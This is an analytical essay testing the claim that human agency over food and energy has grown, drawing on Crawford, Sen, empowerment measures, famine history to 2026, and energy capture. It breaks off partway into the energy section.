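# Human Agency over Food, Energy, Manufacturing and Transport, Its History, Causes and Future

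## The claim that human agency has grown, and what agency means

Agency is the ability to choose among outcomes and to bring the chosen one about. A farmer who decides in spring to have wheat in autumn, and usually gets it, has more agency over food than a forager who eats whatever grows nearby. Several writers on technology and economic history hold that humanity as a whole has gained agency over thousands of years, and that this gain is more fundamental than the rise in incomes or the fall in disease. Food, energy, manufacturing and transport are good areas in which to test the claim, because people in every period have needed food, energy, goods and a way to travel, and historians know enough about all four to compare periods.

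Jason Crawford, founder of the nonprofit Roots of Progress Institute, has made the claim central to a book. He published *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* as a series of essays in his newsletter, The Roots of Progress, from 2024 to October 2025. MIT Press has scheduled a revised version, *The Progress Manifesto*, for May 2027. The historical argument, in chapter 2, *The Surrender of the Gods*, is a sketch, and Crawford has been open about this. He wrote in *Announcing The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* that a manifesto should state a worldview vividly, and that the full case would take him another decade or so.

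### Three eras

In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, Crawford (2025) identifies only three basic modes of production in human history, which define the stone, agricultural and industrial ages. Chapter 2 follows the same order.

On this account, people before farming ate the plants and game they came across and made their tools, clothes and shelter out of wood, stone, hide and bone. Fire let them temper these materials but not turn them into new ones. They had no source of power except their own muscles, and as nomads they owned only what they could carry. When the local food ran out, they moved on. They could do little to foresee or respond to changes in the weather or climate.

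People began farming more than ten thousand years ago and started to eat what they had sown and raised. Settling in one place mattered as much as the crops, because settled groups could build large furnaces hot enough to smelt metal, blow glass or burn limestone, producing materials that people could not simply gather. People also used wind, water and animals to add to their own strength. Much still depended on chance. Frost or blight could destroy a harvest, ironmakers had no thermometer and no test for impurities in the ore, and ships' captains had to wait for wind.

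Industry removed much of that chance. Farmers with irrigation depend less on rain, steelmakers measure the composition of an alloy to hundredths of a percent, and anyone with an engine and fuel can produce motion at any hour and almost anywhere. Economic growth also sped up. By Crawford's figures, the world economy grew by under 0.01% a year while people foraged, by a fraction of 1% once they farmed, and by a few percent a year after they industrialized, though economists have reconstructed most of the early figures from scant evidence.

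The shift from foraging to farming complicates the claim that human agency has grown. Early farmers were shorter than foragers, which suggests worse nutrition, and they probably worked harder. The geographer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in history. Crawford answers that a mistake implies a choice, and that a growing population or a changing climate more likely pushed foragers into farming than any decision they made. This is a good defence of the farmers' judgement, but if nobody chose farming, then the largest early gain in what people could do was unplanned, and the people who gained these abilities also had a poorer diet.

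### The argument in five premises

Crawford tells all this as a story. Set out as an argument, it has four premises that support a conclusion about the past, and a fifth about the future:

1. Early people took the essentials as nature gave them.
2. Since then, supply has become more ample, more reliable and more varied.
3. New hazards and new dependence have not cancelled the gain.
4. People's ability to respond to change has kept pace with change.

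   So human agency has grown.

5. The causes of this growth persist, so agency will go on growing.

The opening premise, that foragers took nature as it came, is true only to a degree. One reader who commented on the chapter at The Roots of Progress mentioned that Aboriginal Australians managed their land with controlled burning. Another objected that foragers had few needs and ample means, moved along seasonal routes they knew intimately, and could walk away from a bad situation as the citizens of modern states cannot. Crawford's chapter partly answers this objection by noting that even foragers who liked their way of life could not keep it when the environment changed. That seems right about the supply of essentials, but it does not address the freedom to walk away from other people, which settled life may well have reduced.

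The premise about supply combines three claims, and one can be true while another is false. A mill on a strong river has ample power until the river freezes, and a village can have a dependable harvest of one dull grain. Judging whether supply has improved in all three respects, and by how much, requires the historical record of each essential.

Crawford describes progress on hazards as two steps forward and one step back, and argues that people now find and remove new dangers far better than they used to. People used lead and asbestos from antiquity but understood the harm only in the twentieth century, whereas scientists traced the thinning of the ozone layer to chlorine compounds in products such as aerosols, and governments then phased those compounds out almost completely. Samuel Butler's complaint in 1863 that people were becoming the servants of their machines also bears on the claim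 that human agency has grown, since people who gained supplies but became equally dependent on machines would have gained no agency. Judging the claim requires weighing gains against losses, which is hard when the gains come every day and the worst losses come rarely. Past hazards that people overcame show that many setbacks were temporary, but not how large the next one will be.

The premise about responding to change depends on how fast people adapt compared with how fast their circumstances change. Alvin Toffler feared in 1965 that change would outrun most people's capacity to cope. In *Do we get better or worse at adapting to change?* Crawford replies that this capacity is not fixed, because science has helped people detect changes sooner, and communications, transport and flexible manufacturing have helped them respond faster. He adds that he thought of his examples off the top of his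 head and may have fallen into confirmation bias. More examples would still not complete the argument, because people can get better at adapting every decade and still fall behind if the pace of change increases more.

In *The Flywheel*, chapter 6 of the manifesto, Crawford argues that growth strengthens its own causes. A larger economy pays for more research, research raises productivity, and higher productivity enlarges the economy again. If so, the growth of the last few centuries was not an accident, and we should expect that more is possible. But Crawford writes in the same chapter that progress is "not automatic or inevitable", and that some of its drivers have already reversed. Of people's growing ability to adapt, he says "there is no guarantee that it will continue". He therefore doesn't support the strong form of the fifth premise, the forecast that agency is bound to keep growing.

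It would be odd if he offered a guarantee, because someone who thinks that people increasingly choose their future has to allow that they might choose badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* describes an older view that history has a goal of its own and moves towards human freedom because of it. That view leaves little room for people to advance or obstruct progress.

### What agency is, and what it is not

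Crawford does not define agency in chapter 2, and elsewhere he uses the word in more than one way. His earlier essay *Progress, humanism, agency* treats it as the belief that people's choices and actions shape the future, and contrasts it with fatalism. The Foresight Institute interviewed him about the book for its podcast, and its notes to *Jason Crawford on how technology expands human choice and control* describe agency as "our ability to choose our destiny". The historical claim is about this ability, which is distinct from the belief, since a well-fed population can be fatalistic and a starving one confident.

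In the second half of chapter 2, Crawford defines nature as the absence of human agency, meaning whatever people did not choose to do or create. But people cause many things they do not choose. Crawford gives a climate warmed by industrial carbon dioxide as an example of something unnatural, since people caused the warming, though nobody set out to produce it. Much of the modern world likewise results from human actions without anyone having chosen it. A world with less nature in it therefore does not automatically have more agency, because agency requires that somebody could have chosen the result.

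Agency differs from capability, which is what people can bring about, whoever decides whether to do it. A railway gives a country the capability to send grain to a hungry district. The people of the district have agency in the matter only if they can get the grain sent, for example by paying for it or voting for it.

A reader called Ben made a related point to Crawford in the comments at The Roots of Progress. Ben granted that people's abilities had multiplied, but took agency to mean exercising free will, or at least feeling that one does, and doubted that people on social media feel this. Ben suggested that a critic could chart rates of addiction to drugs and gambling and argue that capabilities had risen dramatically while agency had on average fallen. Crawford answered that people remain free to use these abilities, even if they never do. Ben mostly agreed, but mentioned having struggled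 with addiction and knowing situations where a person can feel totally powerless.

Feeling in control is a poor guide to whether one is in control, since a gambler can feel in command of a roulette wheel and a competent driver can feel helpless in traffic. If the complaint about social media is only that people feel adrift, it does not refute the claim that human agency has grown. Addiction is a stronger objection to Crawford, because a person who resolves to stop and cannot is failing to bring about a chosen outcome, which is a loss of agency under the definition given at the start. Crawford's reply applies to people who could put the phone down and don't, but not to those who have tried and failed.

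Reliability is how often the intended result follows, despite weather, pests, impurities and other chance events. Agency requires it, because a choice that works one time in ten is of little use. But reliability is not enough for agency, since a prisoner's meals arrive reliably and the prisoner does not choose them. The number of options can also be a misleading measure of agency. Crawford cites the dozens of flavours of cereal and pasta sauce on supermarket shelves as a sign of how far choice has grown, but the extra flavours only matter to shoppers who can tell them apart and care about the difference.

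People most often confuse agency with well-being, or how well a person's life goes. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen separated the two in his Dewey Lectures of 1984. Agency in Sen's sense covers whatever goals a person has reason to value, including goals that may do the person no good, as when someone goes hungry for a cause. Sen liked to contrast fasting with starving. Both harm the body, but the person who fasts could have eaten. *Reply to Progress, Humanism, Agency*, from the forum LessWrong, gives a similar case in which one person chooses to walk into danger and the state sends another into the same danger. The expected loss of healthy years is equal, but it still seems reasonable to judge the two cases differently.

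Sen's distinction between agency and well-being affects what can serve as evidence. Height, lifespan and happiness are measures of well-being and bear on agency only indirectly. Farming could therefore have increased agency even though early farmers were short, and longer lives today do not establish that industry increased it. Crawford believes that progress has delivered both agency and well-being, so he needs separate evidence for each.

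### A measure in bits

Researchers who study simulated creatures have tried to measure how much control a creature has, and one of their measures is close to the definition of agency used here. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) observed that a bacterium near plenty of sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with money all have more options than their less fortunate fellows. They rejected counting the actions open to each as a measure of control, because the same action can lead to different results and different actions can lead to the same result. For example, a miller who can start the stones with either hand does not have twice as much control as one who can use only one hand.

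Instead they treated action as a kind of signalling. The action is the message that the agent sends, and the state of the world that the agent later perceives is the message that arrives. Everything in between is a line with more or less noise on it. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had already worked out how much a noisy line can carry. Mutual information, written I(A; S), is the number of bits that the outcome S reveals on average about the action A. It depends on how often the agent takes each action, so one tries every possible mix of actions and keeps the largest value:

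C = max I(A; S), over all probability distributions p(a) of the actions

This maximum is the channel capacity. It is zero when nothing the agent does makes a perceptible difference and rises as the effects of the agent's choices become clearer. Klyubin and colleagues named it "empowerment". Holden Karnofsky, who writes about long-run history and AI, uses that word more loosely for growth in what people are able to do, so "channel capacity" is less ambiguous.

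Suppose a miller decides each morning whether to grind, and the outcome is flour or no flour by evening. If the miller's engine always works, the decision determines the outcome, so anyone who looks in the bin at night knows what the miller decided. The capacity is then 1 bit, the most that a choice between two outcomes can carry.

Now replace the engine with a windmill, and suppose that the wind fails on half of all days, without warning. A day on which the miller decides to rest yields no flour for certain. A day on which the miller decides to grind yields flour half the time. Write q for the share of days on which the miller decides to grind. Flour then appears on q/2 of all days, and the uncertainty about whether it will appear is H(q/2), where H(x) = −x log2(x) − (1 − x) log2(1 − x). Knowing the decision removes all this uncertainty on resting days. On grinding days a full bit remains,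 because the wind is as good as a coin toss. What the outcome reveals about the decision is therefore

I = H(q/2) − q

This is largest when q = 2/5. Flour then appears on one day in five, H(1/5) is about 0.72, and the capacity is exactly log2(1.25), or about 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32 bits.

The windmill works half the time but gives the miller less than a third of the control that the engine does, because an empty bin could mean either that the miller rested or that the wind dropped. If the wind failed on only one day in ten, the capacity would be about 0.76 bits, still nearly a quarter less than with the engine. This gives some precision to the idea, found throughout Crawford's chapter, that reliability matters as much as quantity.

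Capacity also depends on what an agent could do rather than what the agent does. A miller with an engine who grinds every day of the year still has 1 bit of capacity, because the miller could still rest. In this respect the measure is consistent with Crawford's answer to Ben that an unused choice is still a choice.

The capacity depends on what one counts as the outcome. If the windmiller also records each day whether the wind blew, the ambiguity goes away and the capacity rises to half a bit, the average of one bit on windy days and none on calm ones. Over a week, a miller with an engine who fills one sack per grinding day has 7 bits if the outcome is the record of each day's work, but only 3 bits if it is the number of sacks on Sunday night, since there are eight possible totals, zero to seven. The measure is therefore more useful for keeping an argument consistent than for ranking centuries,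 because nobody could compute one such figure for medieval Europe and another for the present day and simply compare them.

Klyubin and colleagues count only the effects that the agent perceives. In their example, a neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire, but if you never perceive the result, you will never know that you have this control, and it adds nothing to your score. Similarly, the people who thinned the ozone layer before anyone had noticed had a large effect on it but, in this sense, no control over it. Instruments on balloons and satellites then made the effect visible and so, by this measure, added to human agency. This supports Crawford's view that better detection is part of the gain and not just a repair to its side effects.

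The calculation does not include the value of the options. If an agent can produce a flash of light in the dark and see it, that adds to its score even if the flash is useless. The miller's 1 bit could likewise be the difference between bread and hunger in a bad year, or between white sacks and brown ones.

The capacity of a mill also doesn't determine who controls it. If a landlord decides when the stones turn, the landlord has the one bit of choice and the miller has none, even though the engine and the flour are the same. The essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* gives a modern example, borrowed from a writer on computer security. Jessica, a teenager, uses an old laptop that she cannot afford to replace and barely understands. After a series of small misfortunes, it silently records her through its camera and microphone. The laptop has capabilities that no medieval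 king could have bought, but someone other than Jessica is choosing among them. Measuring the agency of "humanity" with a single figure would mean treating the landlord and the miller, or Jessica and the intruder, as one person with one set of choices.

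## How control over food has changed

Foragers reduced the risk of going hungry by moving, sharing food and eating many kinds of plants and animals. Farmers, chemists and traders later found other ways to make the food supply more reliable, but almost every method exposed people to a new risk.

### From sowing to world trade

Sowing let people decide where food would grow and roughly when it would ripen, so they depended less on what they happened to find. Herding kept meat and milk nearby, and a family could eat or sell its animals in a bad year. But a farming family relied on one or two crops in one place for most of a year's food. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, a paper on how people came to digest milk as adults, lists a higher risk of famine, a narrower range of nutrients and more infection among the costs of early farming. At first, farming produced more food per hectare, but the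 supply was probably less reliable and less varied.

Each worker also produced little, about 1,000 kg of cereal-equivalents a year according to Crawford at The Roots of Progress. This unit converts other crops into the amount of grain with the same food value. A kilogram of grain contains roughly 3,400 kilocalories, so a year's output would feed about four people if none of it were lost to rats or damp.

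The need to save seed made bad years worse. Medieval English farmers typically harvested about four grains of wheat for each one they sowed. They had to save one for seed, which left three to eat. If the harvest halved to two grains, saving one for seed left only one to eat, a 67% fall in food. Modern wheat returns forty grains or more for each one sown, so halving the harvest would cut the food by little more than half.

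Irrigation made farmers less dependent on rain falling on their fields at the right time, but it made them depend on a river and on whoever lived upstream. Farmers irrigate only about a fifth of the world's cropland, so Crawford's claim that "with irrigation, we no longer depend on rain" is too strong. In the Central American Dry Corridor, a drought-prone strip where many families live off small plots, the first growing season of 2026 was the driest in four decades. More than 75% of the crop failed in many areas, according to *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (2026), a joint release by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and World Food Programme.

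Synthetic fertiliser dealt with exhausted soil. Plants need nitrogen but cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up most of the air. Farmers used to depend on manure, on crops such as clover and beans, whose root bacteria convert the gas, and later on bird droppings and nitrate from South America. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to combine nitrogen with hydrogen under high pressure over a catalyst:

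N2 + 3H2 → 2NH3

The Haber-Bosch process combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia, which manufacturers turn into fertiliser. Carl Bosch scaled up the process, and BASF opened the first plant in 1913. By common estimates, between two-fifths and half of the people alive today eat food that this process made possible. The hydrogen comes mostly from natural gas, so the cost of fertilising a field now depends partly on the energy market.

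Pest control also made harvests depend less on chance. Boll weevils used to ruin cotton across the American South, and the insect phylloxera destroyed vineyards throughout France. Farmers used arsenic compounds against pests before they had synthetic pesticides, which are less toxic to people. But insects and weeds evolve resistance, so chemists have to keep finding replacements. Pests and diseases still reduce the world's wheat harvest by about a fifth.

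Storage spreads the remaining risk over time. If harvests fail independently one year in ten, a village with a full year's grain in reserve runs out only when a second failure comes before it has refilled the granary. Trade spreads the risk over space, and a standard formula gives the size of the benefit. Suppose that n regions of equal size pool their harvests, that each region's harvest varies from year to year by σ (the standard deviation), and that the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The pooled harvest then varies by

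σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the standard deviation (σ) of each region's harvest is 25%, pooling the harvests of ten regions with unrelated weather reduces it to 8%, while pooling those of ten neighbouring regions with a correlation of 0.8 reduces it only to 23%. This is why long-distance trade steadies the food supply more than trade between nearby villages does.

Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) compares two famines in northern China that began in similar weather. The one in the 1870s killed 9 to 13 million people, and the one in the 1920s killed about half a million. An important difference was that by the 1920s people had built transport that let relief arrive quickly. In 2012, drought cut American maize yields to about a quarter below the official spring forecast, but the world's cereal harvest fell by only a few percent.

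Yields have also risen. English wheat fields produced around 0.7 tonnes per hectare in the Middle Ages and now produce between 7 and 9 in most years. The world average for cereals was about 1.4 tonnes in 1961 and is now over 4. Two people with large machines can farm 2,000 acres, which at average American wheat yields comes to more than 1,000 tonnes each, over a thousand times Crawford's figure for early farming. This comparison somewhat overstates the modern farmer's productivity, because other people make the tractors, fuel and fertiliser. Still, most workers in preindustrial societies had to farm. Food is now a key source of income for only a quarter of the world's workers, according to Our World in Data, and fewer than 2% of American workers farm.

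### Whether adopting farming was a mistake

Most of these gains came thousands of years after people began to farm. In a 1987 essay in the magazine *Discover*, Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in history because of the harm he said it did in the meantime. He argued that early farmers ate a poorer diet than foragers, risked starvation if a crop failed, and lived close enough together to spread disease and support a ruling class. Some of his evidence came from skeletons in Greece and Turkey, where men's average height fell by about six inches between the end of the ice age and 3000 BC.

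Later research mostly supports him on the direction of the change. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found declining height in 14 analyses from Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas, though height held steady or rose in some regions. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) reports a study of 407 adult skeletons from central and southeast Europe, which found impaired growth in early farmers, followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

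But height also depends on genes, and many of Europe's first farmers were newcomers with different genes from the foragers already there. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the effect of genes from other influences. They estimated the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans from their long bones and compared them with the heights predicted from their ancient DNA. Relative to these predictions, people of the Neolithic, the first farming period, were on average 3.82 cm shorter than people from before farming. If there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. By the Iron Age, people had regained most of the lost height. When the researchers also allowed for ancestry across the whole genome, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm, and a gap at least that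 large would appear by chance 12% of the time.

This is suggestive but not strong evidence that farming damaged health. Only 24 of the 160 skeletons in a 2021 draft by Marciniak and colleagues were from before farming, and the draft's genetic score explained about 4% of the variation in height, too little to remove much of the influence of genes. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports a dramatic fall in genetically predicted height when farming reached Europe, so part of the decline in actual height probably reflects the arrival of shorter people. Even where growth did suffer, poor health may not be the only reason. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that the bodies of early Mediterranean farmers may have diverted energy from growth to reproduction, because women were having children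 at shorter intervals.

Crawford replied that population growth or climate pushed foragers into farming, a view that rests on the work of several scholars. The economist Ester Boserup argued that people work land more intensively when they have more people to feed. Peter Richerson and colleagues argued that farming started late because it was hardly possible in the last ice age, when the weather swung sharply within decades and the air held less of the carbon dioxide that plants need. Andrea Matranga, another economist, proposed that greater differences between seasons after the ice age made people settle down so that they could store food for the lean months, and that farming followed. In this account, they accepted less food on average in return for a steadier supply through the year. If so, short skeletons are compatible with a more reliable food supply, at least from season to season,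 though food stored for the winter would help little when the whole harvest failed.

If nobody chose farming, it was not a mistake, but Diamond could drop the word "mistake" and still maintain that farming made people worse off. The change was also partly chosen, since people decided each year whether to sow, and some bands presumably decided against it. But nobody chose the combined result of those decisions over thousands of years.

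An unchosen change can still be a gain in agency. Someone who inherits a farm did not bring about the inheritance, but can now do things that were impossible before. Farming had mixed effects on the agency of early farmers. They could choose what to plant, keep a surplus and build things too heavy to carry. But once a valley held several times as many people as its wild food could support, most of them could not go back to foraging, an option their ancestors had. Farmers also displaced less dense societies as they spread, often violently, as the historian Bret Devereaux notes in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025* (2025). The foragers they displaced had no choice and only lost agency. Farming seems to have increased what humanity could do from the start, but most of the gain in agency went to people born much later.

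### The Irish famine

The potato brought the same trade-off within a few generations. It fed more people per acre than any grain, and by the 1840s about three million of Ireland's eight and a half million people ate little else. Many grew a single variety, the Lumper, from pieces of old tubers, so the plants were nearly identical genetically. A disease that could kill one field could therefore kill almost all of them, which means the correlation between fields in the formula for pooled harvests was close to one.

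Potato blight, a disease caused by a fungus-like organism, reached Ireland in 1845 and destroyed perhaps a third to a half of the crop. In 1846 it destroyed nearly all of it. About a million people died in the famine that followed, and at least another million emigrated. Many botanists believed that wet weather rotted the plants and that the mould came afterwards. The German botanist Anton de Bary proved only in the 1860s that the mould caused the disease, and growers had no effective spray until the 1880s.

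The British government could have saved many of the people who died in the Irish famine, even though nobody in 1846 could have saved the potato crop. Robert Peel's government bought American maize in 1845. John Russell's government, which replaced it the next summer, left the food supply largely to private traders and refused to stop Irish farmers and merchants from exporting grain and livestock to Britain. A ban would have helped most in the winter of 1846–47, before large shipments of maize arrived. It could not have made up for the lost potatoes alone, because they had far more food value than the exported grain. Over 1847 as a whole, Ireland imported much more grain than it exported.

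The poor mainly lacked the means to buy what food there was. Amartya Sen calls this a failure of "exchange entitlement", meaning what people can get for their labour or belongings. When the potato crop failed, a labourer who had lived off a small plot lost both the food and anything to trade for other food. The government set up public works, but the wages were often too low to feed a family at famine prices. In the summer of 1847 it switched to soup kitchens, which fed about three million people a day. It then closed them, shifted the cost of relief onto local taxpayers in Ireland, and refused relief to anyone who kept more than a quarter of an acre of land.

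The soup kitchens are strong evidence that the British state was able to feed the hungry. The hungry, most of whom could not vote, had very little agency in the matter. The same blight killed tens of thousands of people in Belgium and the Netherlands, which relied less heavily on potatoes.

### Famine deaths since 1870

Deaths from famine have since fallen greatly. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, which covers famines that killed at least 100,000 people, counts about 130 million deaths between 1870 and 1970 but fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. The average fell from 1.3 million a year to under 200,000, while the world's population grew severalfold. Famines commonly killed over 10 million people a decade in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and now kill one to two million a decade, according to Our World in Data (2025).

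These totals are rough. An older version of the same dataset, which World Peace Foundation researchers based on the lowest credible estimates, had 104 million deaths since 1870 instead of about 140 million. But it also shows a steep decline, from an average of about 928,000 deaths a year before 1980 to about 75,000 afterwards.

Famines have declined more in size than in frequency. About five great famines (those that killed at least 100,000 people) began per decade before 1950, and about four per decade since. This comparison probably understates the improvement, because a fixed threshold is easier to reach in a larger population. Even so, great famines have continued often enough that better farming can't be said to have solved the problem.

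Technology explains only part of the decline. England had its last famine in 1741–42, long before railways or synthetic fertiliser. The deadliest famine on record, in China from 1958 to 1962, happened when both were available. The World Peace Foundation (2025) estimates that it killed 36 million people and lists the cause as government policy, including forced collectivisation of farms, requisitioning of grain and a failure of relief. In Bangladesh in 1974, prices soared and people starved although food per person had not fallen. One explanation, described by Our World in Data, is that floods led people to expect a shortage, and panic buying and speculation then caused one. Sen argued that no functioning multiparty democracy has had a famine, because voters and a free press can punish a government that lets one happen. This pattern broadly holds, though there are exceptions depending on how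 one defines democracy and famine.

### Famine and hunger since 2024

Recent famines show this more clearly. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the international system for declaring famines, ranks hunger in five phases. Famine is the fifth, and its usual threshold for acute malnutrition is 30% of young children, with further thresholds for lack of food and for deaths. IPC reviewers confirmed famine in Sudan in 2024, and it was still spreading as the civil war there entered its twentieth month, according to the Food Security Portal. In August 2025 the Food Security Cluster (2025), which coordinates aid agencies, reported famine in Gaza Governorate and catastrophic conditions for over half a million people in the Gaza Strip. The IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) called that famine "entirely man-made" and said it could be halted and reversed. Israel rejected the finding.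 The committee later also confirmed famine in the Sudanese cities of El Fasher and Kadugli.

UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026) reports that 2025 was the first year in which the annual Global Report on Food Crises, now in its tenth edition, recorded famine in two separate places. The main causes in both were conflict and restrictions on aid.

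Sudan's crisis suggests that good weather is not enough to prevent famine. IPC's *Major food and nutrition crisis persists as conflict enters fourth year* (2026), published in May, reported no area in famine, partly because the people of El Fasher and Kadugli had fled to places with better supplies. Its analysts judged 14 areas to be at risk of famine between June and September. They forecast average to above-average rain and an above-average harvest, but expected the harvest to remove the risk in only one of those areas. In the locality of Um Baru, where fighting kept aid out, 53% of young children were acutely malnourished. allAfrica's *Famine in Sudan Is a Product of War, Not a Natural Disaster* (2026) describes a report by the Somoud Alliance, a Sudanese civilian coalition, that also blames the war and restrictions on aid.

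Hunger still depends partly on the weather, but also on conflict and donors' decisions. In November 2026 FAO and the World Food Programme listed 16 places where they expected acute hunger to worsen. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall, was a major driver in three of the four places new to the list. Conflict was a main driver in 12 of the 16, including the five worst. In Gaza, food security began to improve after the ceasefire of October 2025. Donor funding for food aid and nutrition in the five worst places fell from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $2.0 billion in 2025.

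Long-term hunger is far more common than famine, and it has been falling. About 645 million people, or 7.8% of the world, went hungry in 2025, down from 8.6% in 2022, according to UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026). The European Commission's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026) gives a range of 608 to 696 million. Africa now has more hungry people (309 million) than Asia (292 million). The outlook depends partly on the crisis around the Strait of Hormuz, which has raised energy and fertiliser prices. FAO's chief economist, Máximo Torero, projects that 510 to 520 million people may still be hungry in 2030, not including the effects of El Niño.

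Acute hunger, the kind that requires urgent help, has risen. In 2025 it affected 266 million people in 47 countries and territories, nearly 23% of the population assessed there and almost double the share in 2016. The total was lower than in 2024, but UNHCR attributes the drop largely to missing data, since 18 countries and territories had no comparable figures.

Almost everyone who escapes hunger today does so by buying food. A household in a rich city can eat fruit from four continents in January but could not grow a week's meals on its balcony. UN News reports that processing, transport, wholesale and other work after food leaves the farm make up 70 to 75% of what shoppers pay, so most of the bill goes on services the household could not perform for itself. A smallholder in Malawi who grows maize relies on fewer strangers but can lose a year's food to one dry season. The city household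 has much more agency over what it eats, as long as it has an income and the shops have stock. About 2.69 billion people cannot afford a healthy diet, so they have much less choice even in a well-stocked market.

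## How control over energy has changed

Much of the modern farmer's control over food depends on energy, because tractors burn diesel and fertiliser plants use natural gas. People have always had some energy, but until about two centuries ago most lacked power on demand, meaning energy they could store, move to where they needed it, and scale up to suit the job. Power is the rate of energy flow, measured in watts (joules per second). A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in an average of about 97 watts.

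### From muscle to electricity

Firewood had all three properties. Early humans in Europe learned to make fire at will some 300,000 years ago, according to the historian Ian Morris in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (2022). They could stack wood, carry it and add more to the fire. But fire gave only heat and light. Grinding grain or lifting stone took muscle, and a labourer can sustain only about 75 watts through a working day.

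Draft animals added to human muscle power. A Middle Eastern family working by hand could farm no more than an acre or two per person. Around 6300 BCE, farmers there began harnessing cattle to ploughs, which doubled or tripled the land a family could work. In the Americas, almost all large animals had died out by 6000 BCE, so farmers had to keep relying on their own muscles. Animals can work at most hours and walk to where they are needed, but they are hard to scale up. A horse delivers perhaps 500 to 750 watts, and it eats whether it works or not. In the 1910s, American farmers still used about a quarter of their cropland to feed horses and mules.

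A medieval water wheel gave a few kilowatts, as much as several dozen labourers, but only beside a suitable river. Millers held back water in ponds overnight, and some mine owners carried a wheel's motion a few kilometres over linked rods, so Crawford slightly overstates the limits of wind and water when he writes at The Roots of Progress that "neither can be stored, transported, or scaled up". Nobody could store wind, though, so it suited jobs that could wait, such as draining Dutch fields.

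The first steam engines could run in any weather but were still tied to particular places. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 turned less than 1% of the energy in its coal into useful work, so it paid mainly at coal mines, where fuel was cheap. James Watt and others later built engines that used less coal and could drive machinery. Even so, the historian John Kanefsky estimates that British water wheels still supplied more than three times as much power as steam engines in 1800, and that steam caught up only around 1830.

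Another historian, Andreas Malm, argues that British cotton manufacturers moved to steam power while water power was still cheaper, because steam let them build in towns, where they could easily hire and replace workers. If Malm is right, owners valued power on demand partly because it gave them control over workers, who had little reason to see that as a gain in their own agency.

Electricity let people use power far from where they generated it. A line with resistance R that carries power P at voltage V loses this share of the power as heat:

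share lost = P × R / V²

Raising the voltage tenfold therefore cuts the loss to a hundredth. Transformers made this practical, and in 1896 engineers began sending power from Niagara Falls to Buffalo, more than 30 km away. Electricity also divides easily, so the same line can run a steelworks or a sewing machine. But it is harder to store than coal, which keeps for years in a heap, so grid operators have to match supply to demand from second to second. This hardly troubled users for most of the twentieth century, because power stations stored the fuel for them.

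### Energy captured per person

Morris has estimated how much energy people captured over the last 16,000 years. His measure includes food, animal feed, fuel and the energy in raw materials such as timber and wool. The geoscientist Earl Cook had made a similar attempt in 1971, with figures running from about 2,000 kilocalories per person per day for the early human species *Homo habilis* to 230,000 in modern North America. Cook gave no sources. Morris gathered his own evidence and consistently got numbers near Cook's. These are some of Morris's figures for the leading Western region of each period, from his book *The Measure of Civilization* (2013), with a conversion to watts:

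| Date | Kilocalories per person per day | Average watts |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4,000 | 190 |
| 1 CE | 31,000 | 1,500 |
| 1800 | 38,000 | 1,800 |
| 1900 | 92,000 | 4,500 |
| 2000 | 230,000 | 11,100 |

Morris could use statistics on fuel and output for recent centuries. For earlier centuries, he combined evidence from excavated houses and goods, written records, and observations of recent societies that lived in similar ways, then checked the results against what is physically plausible. Evidence such as shipwrecks or lead pollution in old ice can help show whether activity rose or fell, but it is a poor guide to its level.

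The figures for early periods could easily be wrong by a large factor. The economic historian Paolo Malanima estimated a much lower figure for the Roman Empire, partly because he counted fewer things as energy. If Morris's Roman figure is twice the true one, the modern figure is about fifteen times the true Roman one instead of seven, so an error of that size wouldn't change the conclusion that energy use has risen greatly in modern times. The difference between Rome and 1800 is much less certain, since a 20% error in either figure could eliminate it. Morris also finds long declines, including one from 100 to 600 CE.

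The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow called attempts to measure ancient incomes "a bit silly", and the economist Gregory Clark holds that the average person in 1800 was no better off than one in 100,000 BCE. Morris replies that Clark confuses food with other goods. Skeletons suggest that people around 1500 ate no better than people in 4000 BCE, but they had much better houses with far more in them. Morris estimates that this non-food prosperity roughly tripled.

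This reply is more useful for a claim about agency than for one about well-being, because people with more fuel and tools can do more even if they are no healthier. But energy capture is an imperfect measure of what people can do, because it includes heat that escapes up the chimney. The table also covers only the best-supplied region of each period. The world average today is roughly 2.5 kilowatts per person, about a quarter of the American figure.

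### The price of light

Prices can show what people pay for a result, such as light, rather than how much fuel they burn. The economist William Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, estimated how long a worker had to work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light, roughly what an old 75-watt bulb gives in an hour. For one of the early figures, he burned sesame oil in a Roman lamp and measured the light with a meter. By his estimates, a Babylonian worker around 1750 BCE had to work about 41 hours to buy this much light, a worker using candles in 1800 had to work 5.4 hours, and an American in 1992 had to work less than half a second.

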